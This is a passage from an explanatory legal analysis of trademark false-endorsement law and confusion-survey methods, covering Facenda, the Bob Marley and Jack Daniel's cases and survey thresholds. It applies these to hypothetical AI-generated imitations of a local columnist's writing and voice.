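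The trial judge found that six factors favoured the estate and one, actual confusion, favoured the NFL. He thought buyers' care did not apply, and he ruled for the estate without a trial. On appeal, Judge Ambro set that ruling aside because the trial judge had weighed disputed evidence. NFL Films executives testified that they believed they had the right to use the clips in a documentary, but internal emails called the programme a "promo", and a trial was needed to decide whom to believe. The case study *Facenda Jr. v. NFL Films, Inc* reports that the parties settled before the trial on confusion took place. The estate had already kept its win under Pennsylvania's right of publicity, which does not require proof of confusion.

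Tushnet (2009) thought the ruling stretched trademark law a long way. She wrote that if the estate may control the voice for unspecified future products, the claim resembles a right of publicity with "extra pretense that we care about confusion". The trial judge's findings on the factors give her some support. Only the fourth factor concerns direct evidence of what viewers believed, and the estate had none but won on nearly all the others.

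### A jury verdict over Bob Marley T-shirts

A jury weighed these factors in *Fifty-Six Hope Road v. A.V.E.L.A.* Weintraub's *Bob Marley and Federal False Endorsement Claims* (2015) goes through the case factor by factor. Bob Marley's children owned a company that licensed his image for clothing, and other companies sold T-shirts with his face on them. The jury found false endorsement and awarded almost $800,000, and legal fees added about $1.5 million.

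On appeal, nobody seriously disputed the first three factors. Marley was famous among the people who bought the shirts, he had sold such merchandise in his lifetime, and the picture was of him. The dispute was over actual confusion. The family had run a survey in which one group saw the defendants' shirt and another saw a shirt showing an unknown man with dreadlocks. Almost twice as many people in the first group thought that Marley or his heirs had given permission. The appeals court accepted this as some evidence of confusion and said that flaws in the survey would affect only its weight.

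In the Marley case, both sides sold through the same shops. The defendants' own representatives described shirts costing $7 to $15 as "an impulse purchase", which suggested that buyers took little care and so weighed against the defendants. The jury could infer intent from their use of a nearly identical photograph against the same coloured stripes. Neither side addressed whether the product lines were likely to expand. Because Marley himself was not the plaintiff, the court added a ninth factor, how strongly the public connected his image with the plaintiff company.

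The judges had to read the evidence in the Marley family's favour because the jury had sided with the family. They decided that a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict, which did not require them to agree with it. The defendants had also failed to develop a defence called aesthetic functionality, which might have let them argue that people buy a Marley shirt because they want his face on it. Babe Ruth's daughters lost their case over a commemorative calendar on similar reasoning, so a defendant who developed this argument might have done better.

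The defendants argued that the verdict amounted to a federal right of publicity, much as Tushnet had said of *Facenda*. The court answered that a plaintiff under the Lanham Act must also prove likely confusion. How much that requirement adds depends on which beliefs count as confusion. A buyer who assumes that any shirt with a celebrity's face must have been made with permission is confused in the sense the survey measured, even if she would have bought the shirt anyway.

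### Which factors decide cases

Courts usually say that no single factor decides the outcome. To check, Beebe read all 331 reported federal trial court opinions from 2000 to 2004 that made substantial use of a confusion test. These were trademark cases in general, so they show how judges handle lists of factors but not how they treat celebrities in particular.

A few factors were enough to account for the results, although judges on average passed over only about a tenth of the factors on their court's list. The plaintiff lost when the judge found that the two marks were not similar, and nearly always lost when the judge found that the products were not closely related. When a judge found that the defendant had acted in bad faith, the plaintiff won. This was as true in New York's federal courts as elsewhere, although their appeals court had called intent irrelevant. Parties seldom offered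 surveys, and judges seldom relied on them.

Beebe found that judges tended to "stampede" the remaining factors into line with the result, especially when they found infringement. He thinks that judges decide on the basis of a few core factors and then adjust their findings on the rest to match. Research on decision making has also found that people's conclusions change how they see the evidence. Beebe does not regard deciding from a few factors as a failing in itself, and suggests that it more likely reflects ingenuity than limited ability.

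His finding on intent could be read another way. If judges adjust some findings to fit a result they have already reached, they may do the same with bad faith. A judge who has decided that a copy is confusing may find it easy to believe that the copier meant it to be, and the counts can't show which conclusion came first.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. Lim (2022) found that courts often "economize" by analysing only a handful of factors, or "fold" one factor into another, and so end many cases early. The legal news service MLex describes a larger follow-up in which a researcher named Reichert used an AI model to study about 4,000 opinions issued from 2000 to 2025 by the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, which rules on registrations, not infringement. Reichert concluded that similarity of the marks and similarity of the goods decide the outcome, and that once both are present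 "the rest is mere recital". Lim (2023) proposes reducing the test to three core factors with two safe harbours, and having courts use deep learning to apply it more consistently.

If false endorsement cases follow the same pattern, courts rely mostly on how close the likeness is, how well the person fits the product, and whether the defendant meant to deceive. Because Carter's imitation was nearly perfect and the agency had discussed the risk and gone ahead, a court hardly needed the other factors to decide that case.

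### The columnist's four outputs

The table applies the eight factors to the imitation column about the parking charge. (A) is the private pastiche, (B) the same text published under an invented name, (C) the same text under her byline, and (D) a recording in a synthetic voice like hers that names no speaker. The entries are judgements about a hypothetical case, and a court could disagree with several.

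| Factor | (A) Private | (B) Invented byline | (C) Her byline | (D) Unnamed voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | High; the user asked for her | Her name is well known locally, her style perhaps less so | High locally | High among her radio listeners, low elsewhere |
| Relatedness | Very close | Very close | Very close | Very close |
| Similarity | Close in style | Close in style, different name | Same name, close style | Close in voice and style |
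| Actual confusion | None | Unknown | Unknown, but likely | Unknown |
| Channels | None | A local news site, near her own market | The same | Depends on where the user releases it |
| Care | Irrelevant; the user knows | Probably low | Probably low | Probably low |
| Intent | Amusement | Unclear | Strong sign of deceit | Depends on why the user chose the voice |
| Expansion | She already writes columns | She already writes columns | She already writes columns | She already broadcasts |
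| Likely finding | No confusion | Uncertain | Confusion | Confusion where people know her voice |

(A) and (C) come out as expected, but (A) shows why simply adding up the rows is a mistake. Recognition, relatedness, similarity and expansion all favour the columnist in (A), yet the only reader knows exactly where the text came from. The factors are clues to what an audience probably believes, and they are misleading when there is no one to be fooled.

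(B) depends on what the judge compares. If he compares only her prose with the imitation, the two are very similar and (B) looks like (C). If he compares everything readers see, including the byline, the names are different, and in Beebe's sample a finding of dissimilarity was enough to defeat the plaintiff. The user's intent doesn't settle the question either, because someone might invent a byline to avoid claiming to be her or to hide that he had copied her.

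(D) depends on whether listeners know her voice. In a city where hardly anyone does, the recording could be just as exact and the user just as dishonest. A judge who followed the pattern in Beebe's data and gave most weight to similarity and bad faith might find confusion that a survey there would not.

A model asked to write the column has only part of this information. It can often determine whether the person is well known, and it has some control over how close the imitation is. It also has the information that she writes about city politics and that the requested column is on the same subject. It usually has no information about where the text will appear or how carefully anyone will read it. A request for her style is consistent with the intentions behind (A), (B) and (C).

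Some requests reveal far more. Suppose the ad agency Tracy-Locke had asked a speech model for a Doritos commercial in Tom Waits's voice for national radio. The request would have named the singer, the product and the channel. Waits had publicly refused to endorse anything, so a model could also have inferred that he was unlikely to consent. But there would have been no evidence of actual confusion, because nobody had heard the commercial yet.

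## How a confusion survey is designed and scored

The witnesses in Tom Waits's case proved that the imitation fooled some listeners, but not how many. A confusion survey estimates the share of people fooled. Researchers show the disputed item to a sample of the people likely to come across it and ask who is behind it. They then subtract the mistakes that their questions would have produced anyway. Most surveys follow one of two formats, Eveready or Squirt, each named after a lawsuit.

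### The Eveready and Squirt formats

Union Carbide had sold batteries and flashlights under the name Eveready for decades when, in 1969, another company began importing lamps labelled Ever-Ready. Jerre Swann's history of confusion surveys in The Trademark Reporter (2023) describes the survey Union Carbide offered in its lawsuit. Interviewers showed people one of the lamps and asked who they thought put it out, why they thought so, and what else the same company put out. Only 0.6% named Union Carbide, but 54.6% said that whoever put out the lamp also put out batteries, so they had connected the lamp with the battery maker. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted those answers as evidence of confusion.

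Eveready surveys still show people only the disputed item, so any link to the older brand has to come from their own memory.

The Squirt format comes from a 1980 appeal in which the maker of the soft drink Squirt objected to Seven-Up's Quirst. Interviewers played commercials for both drinks and asked listeners whether the same company or different companies put them out. Respondents don't need to remember the older brand, because the researcher presents it to them.

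Swann chooses between the formats based on how buyers would compare the two brands in real life. Eveready suits a brand that buyers already have in mind when they see the newer one. Squirt suits a less familiar brand whose products compete so closely with the newer brand's that buyers will see both. If a brand fits neither description, Swann thinks there is effectively no opportunity for confusion.

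Experts disagree about how familiar a brand must be for an Eveready survey. Bruce Isaacson and Keith Botner, in The Trademark Reporter (2021), distinguish unaided awareness (naming Coca-Cola when asked to list soft drinks) from aided awareness (recognising the name when prompted). They tested brands of both kinds and concluded that an Eveready survey can detect confusion with a brand that few people would list, provided that enough people recognise it when prompted. If few people recognise it even then, the survey will not detect confusion, regardless of what the newcomer does.

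The columnist is well known in her city, so an Eveready survey of local readers could work for output (B), the imitation published under an invented byline. But (B) gives readers a weaker cue than the lamp did. The lamp had almost exactly the older brand's name, while readers can connect (B) to the columnist only through its prose. A low score could mean that readers were not fooled, had never heard of her, or knew her name but not how she writes. The researcher can separate these by asking respondents whether they know her and how often they read her, at the end of the survey because asking at the start would put her name in their heads.

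An Eveready survey can test for reverse confusion if researchers instead show people the older product, here one of the columnist's own columns, and count how many credit it to the newcomer.

### Whom to ask and what to show them

Gerald Ford's survey for Jack Daniel's is a good example to follow step by step because the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2023) reprints his report, every answer he counted as confused, and the other side's objections. The whiskey company's lawyers hired Ford, a marketing researcher, to find out whether people thought Jack Daniel's had made or approved Bad Spaniels, VIP Products' dog toy.

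He surveyed adults aged 21 or over who expected to buy a dog toy within six months. He used a separate poll of 956 people to estimate the likely age and sex of such buyers, then filled quotas from an internet panel to match. He excluded people who worked in advertising, market research or the dog toy trade. In April 2015, 418 people completed the survey, and neither they nor the staff who ran it knew who was paying for it.

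The survey population determines whose mistakes count. For (B), it should be people who read the local news site, including those who have never heard of the columnist, but not the user who asked for the column.

Ford then tried to recreate a shop on a screen. Respondents first saw a photograph of a store display with many dog products, including Bad Spaniels. Next they saw a close-up of the front of the toy and the back of its hang tag, which carried a disclaimer of affiliation with the Jack Daniel distillery. Ford asked them to look at the toy as if they were thinking of buying it, and he excluded anyone who could not see it or read the tag clearly.

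At Ford's deposition, VIP's lawyer pointed out that respondents saw photographs of the toy and couldn't squeeze it. They also couldn't see the letters BS on top of the cap, and part of the brand name, Silly Squeakers, was hidden on the front of the tag. Ford thought a hidden detail mattered only if it would have told buyers who made the toy. The letters on the cap probably wouldn't have done that, and although the brand name would have, respondents could read it on the back of the tag.

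A survey can show a column on a news site as readers would see it, with its headline, byline and surrounding articles, but it is harder to reproduce how people read. A respondent who has agreed to answer questions about a column will probably read it more closely than an ordinary reader, and might notice the columnist's writing habits or the strange byline when an ordinary reader would miss both.

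### What to ask

Ford's respondents answered four groups of questions:

1. "Who or what company do you believe makes or puts out this product?"
2. What other products, if any, does the same company make or put out?
3. Is the product made or put out with the authorization or approval of any other company, and if so, which?
4. Does whoever makes it have a business affiliation or connection with any other company, and if so, which?

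Ford's first two groups of questions concern source and follow the Eveready survey. The others cover approval and connection, looser relationships that section 43(a) also mentions. Ford asked people who named a company why they had named it, and then whether anything else made them say so. Everyone was told at the start that having no opinion was an acceptable answer. Half the respondents got the question about connection before the one about approval, and the order of the "is" and "is not" options also varied, so that neither option gained from coming first.

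None of the questions mentioned Jack Daniel's. This matters because a question can create the belief it is meant to detect. Swann gives two examples. In a dispute over the video game Donkey Kong, a survey asked whether the people who produce the King Kong movies had approved the game, and the court called this "an obvious leading question". In another case, a judge objected that merely asking whether two advertisements came from the same company gave the impression that they were related. Squirt surveys are more open to this criticism than Eveready surveys because they have to show respondents both brands.

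Ford's third and fourth questions are milder, but they still raise the possibility that another company is involved. Someone who had never thought about permission may start to when asked. Offering a "don't know" option helps a little, but the main protection is to ask a second group exactly the same questions about something else.

### The control

Some people will give the confused answer whatever they see. Ford gave the example of athletic shoes. When people are shown any pair and asked who makes it, some will say Nike, even if the shoes have no swoosh, because Nike sells so many shoes. A control measures how often this happens. A separate group sees a version of the item without the disputed feature and answers the same questions, so the feature can't have caused any confused answers in that group. Ford compared the control to the placebo in a drug trial.

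Controls are fairly recent. Ford says trademark researchers worked without them for about 25 years, relying on the question "why do you say that?" to show what had caused the confusion. The original Eveready survey had no control, and Swann thinks this substantially inflated its figure of 54.6%. The name on the lamp would remind people of a famous battery brand, so they would answer "batteries" when asked about the company's other products. Similarly, in a 1964 case over Cadillac boats, people answered "cars" when asked what else the boat company made. The trial judge in the Eveready case noticed the parallel, but the appeals court never properly dealt with it.

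Ford's control was an invented dog toy that kept the name Bad Spaniels and the picture of the dog. It had none of the features that Jack Daniel's claimed as its own, such as the square bottle, the black cap and the black label with white lettering.

VIP's expert, the marketing professor Stephen Nowlis, said that this control made the results meaningless. He argued that the two versions should be as alike as possible except for the feature under test. Ford's control was shaped like a wine bottle, with gold around the neck, a yellow hang tag instead of the black one, and "Poo Poo" instead of "The Old No. 2". Only one person in the control group mentioned Jack Daniel's, and Nowlis took this as a sign that the control was defective. He argued that if respondents had thought of whiskey at all, more of them should have guessed such a famous brand.

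Ford held that a control must leave out everything the survey is testing, and Jack Daniel's was claiming the whole combination of features. The two experts disagreed about which features belonged to Jack Daniel's. VIP said that other whiskeys also come in bottles with ribbed necks, black caps and white lettering on black. If those features are common to whiskey, a control should keep them, so that the net figure doesn't include people who were only reminded of whiskey in general. If a control that looked like an ordinary whiskey bottle had led 10% of people to name Jack Daniel's, Ford's net figure would have fallen from about 29% to about 19%, with no change in responses to Bad Spaniels.

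The hang tags also differed. The real tag named the distillery to disclaim any link with it, and the control tag left that line out, so only the test group read the words "Jack Daniel". One respondent who named Jack Daniel's as the maker explained that it "said so on the tag". If the disclaimer itself prompted some answers, comparing the two groups would not remove them.

### Turning answers into a count

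Because the questions are open, someone has to read the answers and sort them into categories. Ford put 62 of the 211 people in the test group in the Jack Daniel's category. Another 74 named the toy's own brand or company, 30 named someone else, and 45 didn't know. In the control group of 207, one person was in the Jack Daniel's category. Ford counted each person once, even if they mentioned the whiskey several times.

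The 62 respondents made different mistakes. Keyes repeated the survey in 2023 with a more explicit hang tag. In *Will Bad Spaniels' New "Disclaimer" Keep VIP Products Out of the Doghouse*, he counted how many of the 62 named Jack Daniel's only on the approval question or only on the connection question. The table shows his counts beside the answers Ford printed.

| How the person linked the toy to Jack Daniel's | People | Share of the 211 |
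|---|---|---|
| Named it as the maker | 23 | 10.9% |
| Named it only as having given approval | 23 | 10.9% |
| Named it only as having a business connection | 4 | 1.9% |
| Other answers, such as naming it as the maker's other product | 12 | 5.7% |
| Total | 62 | 29.4% |

Fewer than half of the people Ford counted as confused thought that Jack Daniel's made the toy. The one person he counted as confused in the control group had suggested only a business connection, so net confusion about the maker was 10.9% on the strictest count.

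Ford was also generous in deciding who counted as confused. He included one respondent who wrote that Jack Daniel's probably made no dog products but must have approved the label. Another called the toy a "knockoff" but still thought Jack Daniel's had approved it. A third reasoned that the makers of a spoof would need permission to avoid a lawsuit. Ford said at his deposition that someone who misunderstands the law in this way still counts as confused, because the survey measures what people believe.

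Researchers should make similar decisions about the coding rule for the columnist before they see any answers. A reader who attributes (B) to "the woman who does the Tuesday column" has identified her without knowing her name, like the people who said "batteries", and should count. A reader who gives the invented byline as the writer and adds that "he's copying her" should not count, because that reader has noticed the imitation. So a mention should count only when she is the answer to a question about who wrote, approved or is connected with the column, not when she appears in the reason for another answer. Whoever sorts the answers shouldn't know which group they came from.

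### Subtracting and working out the margin

Net confusion is the share of the test group that was confused minus the share of the control group. In Ford's survey it was

62/211 − 1/207 = 29.38% − 0.48% = 28.90%.

Another 418 people would have given a slightly different figure, and the usual way to show by how much is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the survey many times and worked out an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two shares and n₁ and n₂ for the sizes of the two groups. The interval is then

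(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

The square root is the standard error, the typical amount by which the difference varies by chance from one sample to the next. The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

For Ford's survey, the first term under the square root is 0.2938 × 0.7062 / 211, or about 0.00098. The second is 0.0048 × 0.9952 / 207, or about 0.00002. The square root of their sum is 0.0317, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.062. Net confusion was therefore 28.9%, plus or minus 6.2 points, or about 23% to 35%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the test group, because nearly everyone in the control group gave the same kind of answer. The formula is unreliable when a count is as low as one, but a method designed for small counts gives almost the same range here.

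The interval accounts only for chance in who was sampled. Ford's respondents were volunteers from an internet panel, chosen to fill quotas, and they may not think like other dog owners. The interval also doesn't account for a badly chosen control. If Nowlis was right about the wine bottle, the whole range is too high.

In 2018 the trial judge relied on the survey and called its 29% result "nearly double the threshold" for infringement, which by convention is around 15%. According to *Jack Daniel's Remand, Part I* (Keyes, 2025), the same judge gave the survey "little weight" in January 2025 because it might not have allowed for the toy's being a parody, and decided that confusion was unlikely. VIP still lost then on a separate claim that the toy tarnished the whiskey's reputation, but Judge Smith later ordered judgment for VIP on that claim too (*VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties*,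 2026).

### A survey for the columnist

Here is how an Eveready survey of (B) might go. The numbers are invented.

Researchers recruit 400 adults who have read the local news site in the past month and split them at random into two groups of 200. Everyone sees the site's front page and then opens one column about the new parking charge. The test group reads the imitation, which opens with a price, uses first names and includes an unanswered question. The control group reads a column with the same subject and opinions in a neutral style. Both columns carry the same invented byline.

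The questions follow Ford's, starting with who respondents believe wrote the column. Most will copy the byline, so the second question, about what else this writer has written, matters more than it did for the dog toy. A reader who suspects a pen name may give the byline first and then list the columnist's regular column among the writer's other work. The questions about approval and connection come next, with a request for reasons each time.

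Suppose 58 people in the test group name the columnist in answer to one of these questions, and 14 in the control group do. The shares are 29% and 7%, so net confusion is 22%. The standard error is

√[ 0.29 × 0.71 / 200 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 200 ] = 0.0368,

and 1.96 times that is about 7 points, so the interval runs from about 15% to 29%. That is a wide range, and narrowing it is expensive. To halve the margin, the researchers would need about four times as many people, or 1,600 in all.

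They should also report separately how many people thought she wrote the column, how many thought only that she had approved it, and how many suspected some looser connection. A single total can hide very different mixtures of beliefs, as the Bad Spaniels answers show.

### What the control column should keep

The 14 people in the control group who named her had read nothing in her style. They presumably thought of her because she is the person in that city who writes critically about parking charges. Her subject and opinions bring her to mind, as a sports shoe brings Nike to mind. The researchers therefore have to decide whether they are testing her style alone or everything about the column that makes people think of her.

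A survey with four groups instead of two can vary style and content separately. The percentages below are invented. Two appeared earlier, and the other two are for columns about gardening.

| Share who name the columnist | Her usual subject and opinions | Gardening |
|---|---|---|
| Her style | 29% | 15% |
| Neutral style | 7% | 1% |

The imitation has net confusion of 22% against the neutral parking column and 28% against the neutral gardening column. The second figure is higher because it also includes the effect of her subject and opinions. Her style adds 22 points when the column is about parking but only 14 when it is about gardening, presumably because readers recognise her habits more quickly in a column on a subject they expect her to write about. So even a perfectly run survey would not produce a single percentage for her style.

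The survey results don't determine which comparison is right. Anyone may write about parking charges and object to them, and a standard that counted the resulting confusion against a model would give the columnist some control over the topic. That is a good reason to keep the subject and opinions in the control, as Nowlis wanted to keep the ordinary features of a whiskey bottle. Doing so also fits what a developer can change, since the user chose the subject and the model supplied the style. But someone who wants to know how many readers were misled would start from the whole 29%, because the 7% in the control group were also mistaken, even though the style wasn't the cause.

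If the neutral column is so neutral that it reads like a council press release, respondents may stop thinking about columnists altogether, and the control will have the same fault that Nowlis found in the wine bottle. The legal scholar Shari Diamond, whom he quotes, advises that a control "should appear to be a plausible member of the same product category". A better control would be a lively column that expresses the same opinions just as strongly, but in no particular person's style. Someone would have to check that the opinions are still as strong, because a writer or model asked to remove a columnist's style can easily remove some of her indignation too.

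Even a good control of this kind tests her three habits together. The researchers would learn that the combination makes readers think of her, but they wouldn't know whether opening with a price would do so by itself. They could find out by adding groups that each read a column with one habit removed, but each group would need another 200 people.

### A voice line-up for output (D)

An Eveready survey of output (D), the recording in a voice like the columnist's, would play it to local radio listeners and ask who is speaking. The control group would hear the same words in a different synthetic voice, so only the voice would differ, not her subject, opinions or style.

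A Squirt survey of (D) would resemble a police voice line-up. Respondents would listen to the recording and then, after some unrelated material, to four short clips. One clip would be of the columnist reading a real column on the radio, and the others would be of different broadcasters. Respondents would say which of the four speakers, if any, was the person in the recording.

The precautions for a line-up apply here too. The other broadcasters should resemble her in age, sex and accent. If she is the only one with a local accent, people will choose her by elimination. Respondents should also be told beforehand that the speaker may not be among the four, or they will feel obliged to pick somebody. With four voices and "none of them" to choose from, guessing alone would give her about 20% of the answers. A control group again corrects for this. It hears the same four clips after a recording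 in a different synthetic voice, and its share of mistaken choices is subtracted from the test group's.

Voice cloning adds a difficulty that Squirt's makers did not face with soft drinks. A respondent who believes that software produced the recording from the columnist's voice might still choose the columnist's clip because the voice is hers. That respondent has recognised the imitation and is not confused about who spoke. The survey should therefore ask people to explain their choice, and then whether they think anyone approved the recording.

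Under Swann's condition for using Squirt, the format suits (D) if listeners would encounter both voices, for instance because a podcast app lists the recording next to her radio column. Otherwise, the survey creates a comparison that listeners wouldn't make on their own. People who have never heard of her could do as well in the line-up as her regular listeners, because the researchers have just played them her voice, so their answers would show only that the clone is accurate.

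## What survey percentages fail to show

A confusion survey produces a percentage, and someone must then decide whether it is high enough to matter. The Lanham Act sets no threshold. Courts ask whether an "appreciable number" of people would be confused, and lawyers usually treat about 15% as enough.

### Where the 15% line comes from

The 15% line goes back to a 1976 appeal over a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater. The distiller of Beefeater gin offered a survey in which 15% of respondents believed it sponsored the restaurant. The trial judge thought this showed only that a small percentage of people think of the gin when they hear the word. The appeals court disagreed because the people at risk of confusion were "the entire restaurant-going community", but it added that the percentage required could vary from case to case. In 1980 another appeals court saw a "high possibility of confusion"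 when about 15% of the people in a survey associated a sign reading Texon with Exxon.

According to Written Description, the trademark lawyer David Bernstein pointed out in a talk that courts decided these cases before experts routinely used control groups. The 15% in each case was therefore gross confusion, which includes people who would have given the same answer anyway, whereas modern surveys report net confusion.

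The blog asks whether 7% net confusion today should count for as much as 15% gross confusion did in 1976. That depends on how much noise the old surveys contained, which nobody measured. If 8% of people would have linked any English-themed restaurant to a gin distiller, the gin survey's net figure was also 7%. If only 1% would have, its net figure was 14%, and the confusion threshold hardly changes.

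Courts don't agree on one threshold either. *Consumer Uncertainty in Trademark Law* (Beebe, Germano and colleagues, 2023) reports that they typically look for 20% to 25%, and sometimes accept 15%. Below 10%, a survey usually counts as evidence that confusion is unlikely. Between 10% and 20%, the result depends on the other evidence. For example, in the Ninth Circuit's *World Champ Tech, LLC v. Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2025), a survey found net confusion of 12% between Bike+, a cycling app World Champ Tech had offered since 2014, and the Peloton Bike+, an exercise bike released later. The app had hundreds of downloads while both products were on sale, but World Champ Tech could not produce one confused customer, and it lost without a trial. The same court had earlier let a claim go to trial on a figure of 11%, because the parties disputed every other factor.

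Sampling error alone can move a result across these lines. Suppose 14% of a 200-person test group and 2% of a 200-person control group give the confused answer. Net confusion is 12%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 17%. The true figure could be low enough to count against the plaintiff or high enough for the plaintiff to win.

### A percentage of which people

The 10% line makes sense only for surveys, where everyone has looked at the product and answered a question about it. Some courts have applied it to other counts. Quimbee's *1-800 Contacts, Inc. v. Lens.com* reports that in a dispute between two contact lens sellers, a survey showed average net confusion of 7.4%. According to IPwars' *More 'fun' with initial interest confusion*, the appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the survey, partly because of its method. The court then used the share of people who clicked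 on the defendant's search ads instead. That share was about 1.5%, far below 10%, so the plaintiff lost on that point. Eric Goldman's blog explains in *Tenth Circuit Kills the Initial Interest Confusion Doctrine* that a search ad is a remarkable success if even 3% of viewers click on it. Under this approach, courts would almost never find that an advertiser had confused enough people.

In a 2024 case between two law firms, the Ninth Circuit relied on a count of phone calls. Of the 109,322 people who saw the disputed search advertisements, 236 later made calls that suggested confusion. The court called this 0.2% rate more complete than survey evidence. But most people who see a search advertisement ignore it, and the rate leaves out anyone who was confused but didn't call. A developer who divided complaints about impersonation by the number of texts its model had written would also get a figure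 close to zero, whatever readers believed.

Percentages also leave out what people who aren't confused gain. At the event that Written Description covered, Beebe asked about the 85% who were not confused by the Beefeater sign. They may have found it a helpful and witty restaurant name, and they lost it because of the other 15%. For the imitation column about the parking charge, the equivalent group is readers who recognise and enjoy the pastiche. How many confused readers should outweigh them depends on what each group stands to lose, which a survey of beliefs doesn't measure.

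### How sure the confused people are

Standard surveys also count a person who is guessing and a person who is certain as equally confused. Beebe and three co-authors tested how much this matters by rerunning surveys from real disputes and asking respondents how confident they were in their answers.

In one dispute, Anheuser-Busch, the maker of Budweiser, opposed a proposed wine brand called WineBud. Its expert surveyed 400 people and counted 24% as confused. Beebe and colleagues recruited 1,034 wine buyers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks. The researchers asked who put out WineBud, whether that company had a connection with any other, and whether any other company had approved or sponsored the wine. After each answer, they asked respondents how likely they thought it was to be correct. At least once, 183 people (17.7%) named Anheuser-Busch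 or one of its brands, a result that would help the brewer in many courts.

| How likely they thought their answer was correct | People | Share of the 183 |
|---|---|---|
| No idea, just guessing | 81 | 44.3% |
| Somewhat likely | 64 | 35.0% |
| Very likely | 36 | 19.7% |
| Definitely | 2 | 1.1% |

Only 38 people, or 3.7% of the whole sample, named the brewer and thought they were very likely or definitely right.

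The effect was smaller in a Squirt survey of two flavoured vodkas whose bottles both carried a picture of lips. Of 102 people who saw the bottles side by side, 24.5% said the same company made them. Without the answers from people who were guessing or only somewhat confident, this fell to 15.7%, which the researchers describe as too low for most courts, although it is above the 15% line. In a separate group of 99 people, who answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely same company" to "definitely different companies", 35.4% leaned towards the same company and 19.2% did so with confidence. With groups this small, chance could explain the difference between them.

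A control group would not have removed the guesses in the WineBud survey. Subtracting the control group's score removes guesses that people would make about any wine. But someone who has no idea who makes WineBud may guess Budweiser because the name contains "bud", and would not guess it for a wine without "bud" in its name. Such guesses appear only in the test group, so they stay in the net figure, but asking respondents how confident they are identifies them.

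Weak beliefs may also explain why experts get different answers from the same survey design. Beebe and colleagues repeated a survey from a dispute over whether the public saw "Pretzel Crisps" as a brand or the ordinary name of a snack. The original expert found that 55% of respondents thought it was a brand, while Beebe and colleagues found 27%. The two surveys nearly matched on six other names, most of them easier to classify. About half of the new respondents were unsure about Pretzel Crisps. The researchers acknowledge they can't prove that uncertainty caused the gap, since nobody asked the original respondents how sure they were.

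Survey experts began asking respondents how certain they were about a century ago. For a 1921 case over Chero-Cola, the psychologist Richard Paynter showed people a list of names that included Coca-Cola, and later a longer list that had Chero-Cola instead. He found that 28% thought they had already seen Chero-Cola, and more than four-fifths of that group were "absolutely certain". A confidence scale can therefore strengthen a claim as well as weaken it. Beebe and colleagues suspect that later experts dropped the question because trademark owners commissioned most of the surveys and had little to gain from it.

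They propose counting only people who choose the top two levels of confidence because, they argue, strongly held beliefs are more likely to affect what people buy. This is reasonable for wine. It works less well where acting on a mistake is easy and ignoring the message seems risky. A parent who is only half convinced that an email came from the school secretary may still pay for a trip so that their child doesn't miss it. For the columnist, researchers could report both the full count and the high-confidence count. If a fifth of the people who named her in the invented survey of output (B) were confident, in both the test and control groups, net confusion would fall from 22% to about 4%. A reader who merely suspects that she wrote an unsigned opinion about parking has probably not lost much, but repeating a false quotation from her at a council meeting harms both the reader and her.

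### Brands and people that few would name

In The Trademark Reporter, Hal Poret (2019) tested how well the Eveready survey format works for three brands that few people think of first. The format depends on respondents' memories. He asked 300 buyers in each product category to list every brand they could. He then showed separate groups of 200 people the name of an invented product and asked what else the brand made and whether it was connected with another company.

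| Real brand | Listed it without help | Invented product | Linked the product to the real brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta soda | 6.3% | Fanta juice | 56.0% |
| Fila sneakers | 5.3% | Pheela sneakers | 30.5% |
| Kix cereal | 3.0% | Kixx snack bars | 25.0% |

A name similar to Fila's reminded many people of Fila, though almost none of them would have listed the brand. Poret used no control group and argued that he didn't need one. He was testing the complaint that Eveready surveys would miss confusion with such brands, so a somewhat inflated figure would still refute it.

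That defence fits the Fila result better than the other two. For Pheela, respondents had to mention Fila to count as confused. For Kixx, the answer "cereal" was enough, and companies that sell snack bars often sell cereal, so people who had never heard of Kix might have given that answer too. The same is true of the answer "soda" for a juice company. Some of the answers counted in the 25% and the 56% were probably sensible guesses about the food industry.

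All three are national brands that most shoppers have seen many times. The closest human equivalent is a writer whom few readers would name if asked to list columnists, but whose byline many would recognise. Poret's results suggest that an Eveready survey could detect confusion over output (C), which carries the columnist's name. They provide much less evidence about (B), because each of his invented products had a name that matched or sounded like the real brand's, and nobody has run the equivalent test with prose style as the only cue.

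Poret also discusses older brands that the public has never heard of. If a firm sells only advanced weapons to the military and a consumer product has a similar name, an Eveready survey of shoppers would show no confusion. That result would be right, because shoppers who don't know the firm can't mistake the product for its work. A survey about the school secretary's emails would have to question the parents, and showing them a fake would put them on their guard. For private people, then, a survey may be possible only after a fake has been sent, with a sample of its recipients, and that would be too late to help anyone who had paid.

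### How much the wording matters

Even when a survey asks the right people about a well-known brand, the result depends on how the expert phrases the questions. In *Fixing Ever-Ready*, DeRosia (2019) collected the wordings used in twenty surveys by prominent experts and compared them in four studies. The wordings all followed the same accepted format and looked nearly interchangeable, but the choice among them consistently changed the results by enough to put a survey above or below the courts' usual threshold. The effect was the same whether respondents answered from memory or with the product still in front of them.

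An expert can therefore help a client without asking an obviously leading question. Federal courts have already approved different wordings, and the expert can choose one that tends to produce more confusion or less.

DeRosia proposes fixing two standard versions of the survey in advance. A plaintiff would use the wording known to produce lower figures, and a defendant the wording known to produce higher ones. If a plaintiff's survey still shows 25%, wording that favors the plaintiff can't be the reason, and the same logic applies to a defendant's survey that shows 3%. If the plaintiff's version gives 9% and the defendant's gives 19%, the court has a fair range, but the surveys don't settle the question. A developer testing its own model has the same interests as a defendant, so it should use the version that tends to find more confusion.

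### What people suppose the law requires

DeRosia's fix assumes that respondents have a belief that better questions could measure accurately. But answers to questions about approval are often guesses about the law. Beebe and colleagues say that asking whether a company needs permission calls for a legal conclusion, and they expect most people's beliefs about such rules to be weak and easily shaped by what the interviewer seems to want.

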